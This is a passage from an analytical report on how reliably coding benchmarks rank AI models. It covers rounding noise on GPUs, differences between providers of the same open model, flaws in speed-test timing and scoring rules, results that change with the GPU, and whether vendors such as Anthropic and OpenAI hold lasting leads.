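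The agents had the full time available when they earned these early scores, and they might have worked differently with a shorter deadline. On six of the tasks, Hu and colleagues compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total computing time. Astra did better with one long run on all six, while Opus 5.5 did better with short runs on three. The comparison between the models can therefore depend on how a tester divides the time as well as on the total. Opus 5.5 ran in Claude Code and Astra in Codex, so some of the difference may come from the harness.

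### Rounding on the model's servers

Rounding errors are one reason repeated runs differ even at temperature 0. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. The smallest number above 1 it can store is about 1.0078.

In BF16, the total of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which BF16 rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.

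A GPU, the chip that runs most models, splits long sums among many small processors and then combines the parts. How it splits them depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together). On a shared service, the batch size changes with other customers' requests. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the company Thinking Machines Lab identified this variation in batch size as a main reason that most model services give varying answers to the same request.

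These tiny errors matter when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up. On another, the figures were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model chose "have". Every later token can then differ. Reasoning models are especially prone to this divergence because they write long chains of thought, and their top two tokens are often nearly tied.

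Yuan and colleagues measured how GPU type, GPU count and batch size affect coding scores. They ran four small models at temperature 0 on the easy problems from LiveCodeBench, using 12 combinations of these settings. The table shows the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 combinations, with BF16 and with the more precise 32-bit format.

| Model | Reasoning model? | BF16 | 32-bit |
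|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Yes | 2.31 points | 0.29 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Yes | 1.67 points | 0.37 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | No | 1.00 points | 0.25 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | 0.79 points | 0.00 points |

Two testers on different hardware could easily get scores 3 points apart with the first model. The paper's headline figure of 9% is much larger, but it comes from only 30 mathematics problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 points.

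Yuan and colleagues don't report whether the order of models changed. There is no obvious reason for rounding to favour one vendor, so it probably acts like other variation between reruns, and averaging several runs should help. On a set of mathematics problems, the standard deviation between set-ups was 0.8 to 1.6 points for single runs at temperature 0, and 0.3 to 0.6 points for averages of four runs at a normal temperature. Calculating in 32 bits also works, but it doubles the memory and time. All four models tested have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the effect may differ in size in today's leading models.

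### One open model at many providers

Differences between API providers are more likely to affect the order, because they can shift a model's score in the same direction on every run. Anyone with the hardware can host an open-weight model, and some hosts store its parameters in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 to save money. *Forty Questions* (2026) examined 104 endpoints on OpenRouter, each offering one of 14 open models through one provider. The endpoints' declared precision ranged from 16 bits to 4, though some had no declared precision, and prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to 30.

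Tests of the outputs also find differences between providers. In *DiFR* (2025), researchers sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to five providers of Llama 3.1 8B and compared the answers with those of their own 16-bit copy. Some providers' answers matched the copy's much more closely than others did. The researchers warn that a weaker match does not show lower quality, since harmless differences in prompt formatting can also change the output. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) likewise treats the provider as something to measure separately from the model.

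These three studies show that the same model name can stand for different services, but none of them measured coding scores, so they don't show how much the choice of provider affects those scores. A tester could measure this by running the same benchmark at two providers. If 12% of 500 tasks flip between pass and fail from one run to the next, one run at each provider would reveal only differences above about 3 points, while five runs at each would reveal differences above about 1.4 points.

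Failed requests are more direct evidence that the provider can affect scores. If Li and colleagues had left out the runs cut off by provider errors, Kimi K3's Terminal-Bench score in the Pi harness would have been 19% (7 of 37) instead of 11%. It would still have ranked fourth of the five models.

Testers disagree on how to count such runs. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs faster, excludes runs interrupted by an outside API failure but keeps those in which the agent itself used too much memory. Gupta and colleagues count every failure, whatever the cause. Counting provider failures gives customers a better idea of the service. Excluding them gives a better estimate of the model, but could inflate its score if long, difficult tasks are more likely to hit an API error.

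Hosting problems could put open-weight models at a systematic disadvantage. Vendors normally serve their closed models on infrastructure they choose, while a tester may rent DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM from a host that compressed the model or set it up badly. Rerunning the benchmark at the same host wouldn't reveal the problem. The audit in *Forty Questions* cost $7.20 in total, so a tester could afford to check an endpoint before spending thousands of dollars on a full benchmark.

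### Are the speed tests themselves reliable?

Benchmarks such as GSO and SWE-fficiency score how much faster an agent makes existing code, so they need stable timings. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* checks how stable the timings are on these two benchmarks and a similar one, SWE-Perf. The researchers replayed the human programmers' fixes for 740 tasks on four types of Google Cloud machine, three times on each type. The machines had the same amount of memory and number of virtual processors but used different generations of Intel and AMD chips.

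| Benchmark | Tasks | Human fix was faster in all 12 replays | Task met the benchmark's own rule in all 12 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

The last column applies the rule that each benchmark's creators used to select its tasks. GSO's rule, for example, normally requires the fix to make the code at least 1.2 times as fast on every selected test.

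SWE-Perf did worst, although its timings varied the least. Its median fix changed the running time by 0.03%, while the timings for a task typically varied by 1.4 percentage points. In GSO and SWE-fficiency, the median fix cut the running time by more than half, so timing noise rarely hid the improvement.

These replays test the tasks, not the models. They show that some scores depend on a target that varies between machines. The auditors don't report agent rankings for each machine, so their results can't show whether changing the processor would reorder the agents.

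### How the scoring rule changes the order

The audit gives clearer evidence about the effect of scoring rules. It compares eight models that appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, all run in the OpenHands harness. The correlation between the two leaderboards is low (0.452), and nine of the 28 pairs of models change order.

GSO marks each attempt pass or fail, while SWE-fficiency gives each task a ratio, r, of the agent's speedup to the human's. It combines the ratios for all N tasks with a harmonic mean,

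score = N / Σ(1/r),

where any r below 0.001 counts as 0.001. Matching the human on a task adds 1 to the sum, reaching half the human's speedup adds 2, and a ratio at the minimum adds 1,000. An agent that matched the human on 497 tasks but got the minimum on the last would score 498/(497 + 1,000) = 0.33, instead of 1. The ten worst tasks account for 59% to 83% of the sum for each of the eight models.

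The auditors recalculated the SWE-fficiency ranking with a minimum ratio of 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2 to the sum.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency with the smaller penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1st | 3rd | 1st |
| GPT-5.2 | 2nd | 4th | 2nd |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4th | 7th | 4th |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5th | 5th | 7th |
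| Gemini 3 Flash | 6th | 6th | 6th |
| GPT-5 | 7th | 2nd | 5th |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8th | 8th | 8th |

With the smaller penalty, the top four are the same as on GSO, and the correlation between the two rankings rises to 0.90. Under the official rule, GPT-5 would have dropped from second to fourth if it had scored the minimum on just one of the tasks where it matched the human, because its score would have fallen from 0.157 to about 0.12.

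The auditors also applied GSO's pass-or-fail rule to the SWE-fficiency results, which raised the correlation from 0.452 to 0.762. Applying SWE-fficiency's rule to the GSO results instead lowered it to 0.238, so using the same rule on both benchmarks doesn't guarantee agreement. SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean makes rankings depend on a few extreme tasks, which differ between the benchmarks.

A heavy penalty can still be the right choice for a company that can't tolerate one very slow operation, while someone who cares about typical performance would do better with GSO's rule or a median. These recalculations used the same patches from every agent, so the changes in rank come entirely from the scoring. With only eight models, the exact correlations are much less certain than the fact that the order changed.

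### The same models on two GPUs

Changing the GPU can affect some tasks much more than others. *FastKernels* (2026) covers 46 AI model architectures on two types of Nvidia GPU. The average speedup was 1.22 on the B200 and 1.19 on the H200, but for one architecture, Mamba, it fell from 2.10 to 1.08. A benchmark with only a few tasks could therefore give quite different totals on the two chips.

*PTXBench* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared models from five vendors on two GPUs, the H100 and the newer B200. The models wrote kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a GPU, for matrix multiplication and four versions of attention. They wrote them in PTX, a very low-level language that gives access to chip-specific instructions. Every model had the same harness and technical notes and could revise its code over eight turns.

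The table shows the share of turns that produced a correct kernel, averaged over the five operations. In the first two results columns, a kernel counts only if it also used the chip's special instructions.

| Model | H100, special instructions required | B200, special instructions required | H100, any correct kernel | B200, any correct kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.9% | 32.3% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
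| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | 42.1% | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1% | 14.8% | 45.0% | 15.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.1% | 6.0% | 25.6% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |

When the special instructions are required, Opus 4.8 leads on the H100 and GPT-5.6 Sol leads on the B200. The difference is clearest on the hardest operation, where Sol produced a qualifying kernel in 31.2% of its turns on the B200 and Opus 4.8 produced none. Each model had 12 separate conversations per operation, so a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. On the two easier attention operations, Sol leads on the B200 by 1 and 10 points, which could be due to chance.

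When any correct kernel counts, Opus 4.8 leads on both GPUs, by 15.5 points on the H100 and 28.0 on the B200. It usually wrote working code for the B200, but often without the chip's new instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training data contains much less code for the B200, which is about two years newer than the H100. These rates measure whether a kernel works, not how fast it runs, so the change in first place reflects how well each model can use the B200's new instructions.

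## Do vendors differ in ways that last?

When Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on one GPU, the result is about two models, and either company may replace its model within weeks. A difference between Anthropic and OpenAI would have to outlive those models. Earlier, a(m) stood for the effect of the model. Splitting it again gives

a(m) = v(vendor) + r(m),

where v is the part that all of a vendor's models share and r(m) belongs to one release. If v is large, it should appear in the vendor's small models as well as its big ones, at every reasoning effort, and in the next release. Some leads don't get that far. On DeepSWE, Claude Sonnet 5's large lead over GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort was gone at xhigh.

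Adding tasks does little to improve the estimate of a vendor's average performance across releases, because every extra task tests the same release. Suppose each vendor's releases scatter around that vendor's average with a standard deviation of 5 points. If we compare one release from each of two vendors, the estimated difference between the vendors has a standard error of 5 × √2 ≈ 7 points, however many tasks the benchmark has. With six releases from each vendor, the standard error falls to 5 × √(2/6) ≈ 2.9 points.

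A vendor's models could be ahead at everything, or they could be better at coding than expected from their general ability. The evidence for these two claims is quite different.

### The "Claudiness" of benchmark scores

The idea that Claude models have their own profile comes largely from Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, written after Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), which looks for a few weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture most of the differences between models. Here are four invented models, an old and a new one from each of two vendors:

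| Model | Agent tasks | Mathematics | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, old | 40% | 30% | −28 | +7 |
| Y, old | 30% | 40% | −28 | −7 |
| X, new | 80% | 70% | +28 | +7 |
| Y, new | 70% | 80% | +28 | −7 |

PCA first subtracts each benchmark's average, which is 55 for both columns. It then computes a weighted sum of the two results for each model, using the weights (whose squares must add up to 1) that make this sum vary most across models. In this example both weights are 0.71, so the first component is in effect the total score. It separates new models from old ones and accounts for 94% of the variance. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.71 for agent tasks and −0.71 for mathematics, and it separates vendor X from vendor Y, although the calculation uses no information about vendors.

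Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component explains about half of the variance, and all its weights are positive, so it works as a measure of general capability. The second has high positive weights for office work in a simulated company (0.42), two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and the game Factorio (0.33). Its weights are negative for two vision tests (−0.35 and −0.28) and very hard mathematics (−0.26). The five models that score highest on the second component are all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five that score lowest are all from OpenAI and include GPT-4o and GPT-5.

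PCA produces a second component from any table, even one of pure noise, so Epoch AI compared the sizes of its components with those from random data of the same shape. The first was far larger than chance would produce, the second was borderline, and the rest looked like noise.

The clean split between vendors makes the second component more believable than its size alone would. But the five Claude models are closely related and shouldn't count as five independent confirmations. Epoch AI also filled gaps in the table with scores from the five most similar models. If those models were often from the same vendor, this would have made that vendor's models look more alike than they are.

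The analysis has a more basic limit for coding, because "Claudiness", its second component, is mostly about operating computers and is weak evidence of which models repair code best. SWE-bench Verified, GSO and Aider Polyglot, another coding test, all have sizeable weights in the first component, but none is among the seven benchmarks that make up over 80% of the second.

### Later models

Epoch AI has since looked at coding directly. Its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assumes that a model with capability C gets a score of

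1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark with difficulty D, where α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps every D and α fixed and estimates C again from the benchmarks in one field. A model with a general index of 155 and a software engineering index of 160 codes as well as a typical model five points stronger.

On this measure, Claude's coding advantage has lasted. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that Claude models in most generations, including the recent ones, did better on software engineering than their general index predicts. Their weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 have mathematics indices within a point of their general ones, while earlier models had larger gaps.

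Lee's September 2026 figures for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 fit the same pattern. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics and led Fable by 2 points on the general index, but trailed it by 3 on the coding index. That 5-point shift in Anthropic's favour could easily be noise on its own, since the 90% intervals on recent general scores extend about 3 points either way and a coding index can rest on as few as two benchmarks. The pattern's repetition across generations is better evidence than any single gap.

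Kan and colleagues rate GPT-6.2 Astra poorly at software engineering. This is some support from a different tester, but their benchmark has only 206 tasks, or about 19 per field.

Other vendor weaknesses have not lasted. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. According to the forum user tdko, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a horizon of 39 minutes in 2025, compared with about 90 for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. By February 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a horizon of around 6 hours, about the same as GPT-5.2's 5.9. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12.0 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 60.6, so it is unclear whether Google has also caught up with Anthropic.

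Even these vendor gaps depend on the tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task suite and test infrastructure, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to Opus 4.5's therefore rose by 40%, though neither model had changed.

### Different habits, similar scores

Models can also reach the same score in different ways. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from the work of programmers at Meta. Each of its 132 tasks starts with the exact request a programmer typed to an AI assistant, and hidden tests check the result. Much of the code is in Hack, a language used mainly at Meta. In one request, a programmer complained that a search filter had stopped working and pointed to a file where it still worked. The requests often assume knowledge of Meta's internal tools, which a public bug report would have to explain.

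Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 58.2%, but GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within roughly a point of it, a gap of little more than one task. The three models differed no more from each other than repeated runs did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly behind, and the lowest score was 42.9%. Anthropic's own models were therefore spread over about 15 points, while the best models from three vendors were almost tied, so a model's vendor was a poor predictor of its score in this test.

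The three leaders used tools differently, though. Shell commands made up 56% of Gemini's tool calls, while GPT-5.4 relied more on search, with 37%. The study has only one model from each of those two vendors, so these differences may not hold for their other models. The harness also affects which tools a model uses. When Jha and colleagues moved Opus 4.6 from a basic harness to one with about three times as many tools, file searches fell from 31.4% of its calls to 13.4%, and shell commands from 17.0% to 6.1%.

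Differences in output length between vendors can also change with a new model. *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra matches Fable 5.1 on a general index with about a third of the output tokens (27,000 per task, compared with 78,000). On a set of office tasks, Astra averaged 24 turns, while Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both averaged 60. But Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 45 turns on those tasks and used three times as many tokens as Astra on the coding index. Much of Astra's brevity is therefore new, and a team that had set its budget for OpenAI models in August would have had to redo it in September.

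### Who has held first place?

The table lists scores that vendors reported for their own models on SWE-bench Verified and Scale AI's SWE-bench Pro. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* compiles the early Claude figures, among others.

| Release | Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.7% | – |
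| August 5, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | – |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% | – |
| September 29, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.2% | – |
| November 19, 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | – |
| November 24, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 52.0% |
| December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 | – | 55.6% |
| February 5, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 53.4% |
| February 19, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 54.2% |
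| March 5, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | – | 57.7% |
| April 16, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | – |
| April 23, 2026 | GPT-5.5 | – | 58.6% |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 80.3% |

On Verified, GPT-5 took first place from Opus 4.1 after two days, by 0.4 points. Sonnet 4.5 took it back seven weeks later by 2.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was ahead for five days in November, until Opus 4.5 passed it by 3 points, and Anthropic then stayed in front into the spring. For much of that time the lead meant little. Gemini 3.1 Pro came within 0.3 points of Opus 4.5, when a gap on 500 tasks has to reach about 3.5 points to mean more than chance. Only Opus 4.7's 7-point lead over Gemini clears that threshold. From one Claude model in the table to the next, the gains on Verified were 1.8, 2.7, 3.7, −0.1 and 6.8 points, so the typical step was at least as large as most of the leads. (With a modified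 prompt, Opus 4.6 scored 81.4%, which would make the fourth step slightly positive.)

SWE-bench Pro has the same kind of task, but OpenAI's models did better on it. GPT-5.2 passed Opus 4.5 after 17 days, and GPT-5.4 was 4.3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 in March. However, Opus 4.6 led when CAIS ran both models in Terminus 2.

The next lead was the largest in this history. LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* puts Fable 5 almost 22 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Pro. The lead was confined to that benchmark. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, with each model in its vendor's harness, Fable 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. OpenAI also later judged about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro to be broken.

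The general index has a longer and more even record. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, its lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. That sounds like constant turnover between companies, but in eight of the 17 changes, by a count from the scores that Epoch AI published in September, one OpenAI model replaced another. Counting by vendor gives much longer spells:

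| Vendor in first place | Period | Days | Largest lead over another vendor's best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 31 – April 16, 2025 | 16 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | April 16 – November 18, 2025 | 216 | 3.4 |
| Google | November 18 – December 11, 2025 | 23 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 – June 9, 2026 | 180 | 5.8 |

OpenAI led for 396 of these 435 days. Leaving out its more expensive Pro models makes the leads smaller but changes none of the dates. Anthropic then took first place by 0.8 points with Fable 5, and OpenAI regained it in September with GPT-6 Astra.

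Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were the top two models on the index by November 2026, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Hong also gave both models some of Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Their predecessors, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had tied at 65% on such tasks in October, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

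### A lasting profile or a matter of release dates?

Differences in release dates alone could produce leads of the usual size. Between March 2025 and June 2026, a new record-holder on the general index was typically 2.4 points ahead of the best model from any other vendor. Epoch AI finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so 2.4 points is about nine weeks of progress. From Opus 4 to Opus 5, Anthropic released a new Opus model every ten weeks on average, with a median gain of 2.8 points. If all vendors improved at the same rate and took turns releasing models, the newest model would usually lead by about the observed 2.4 points, and a rival's next release would usually erase that lead.

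But if the vendors were equal and took turns leading, they should have split the time in first place more evenly. OpenAI held it for 91% of the days in the table, so release dates alone don't seem to explain its lead on the general index, at least until June 2026. Its advantage may have been small, since a steady lead of a point or two would keep a vendor in first place most of the time. Each score also has an interval of 2 to 3 points, so some of those days were probably ties.

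Anthropic has a stronger claim to a lasting specialty in coding than to a lasting lead in it. Claude models have repeatedly done better at software engineering than at other things, and Anthropic led on SWE-bench Verified for months while OpenAI mostly led in general. The 5-point shift between Fable 5.1 and Astra, if real, is about twice the usual lead on the general index, enough to put a different vendor first. Yet OpenAI was ahead on SWE-bench Pro for part of the same winter, so the specialty is too weak to put Anthropic first on every coding benchmark, even among those that test repository repair.

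How long the profile lasts depends on what causes it. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives all the scores and a developer can only raise them together, with a "contingent" world, where skills are separate and developers have to invest in each one. It takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. On that view, Claude's strength in coding reflects Anthropic's investment, and OpenAI or Google could match it by investing in the same way. The shrinking gap in mathematics fits this explanation, since Anthropic may have narrowed it by investing in mathematics.
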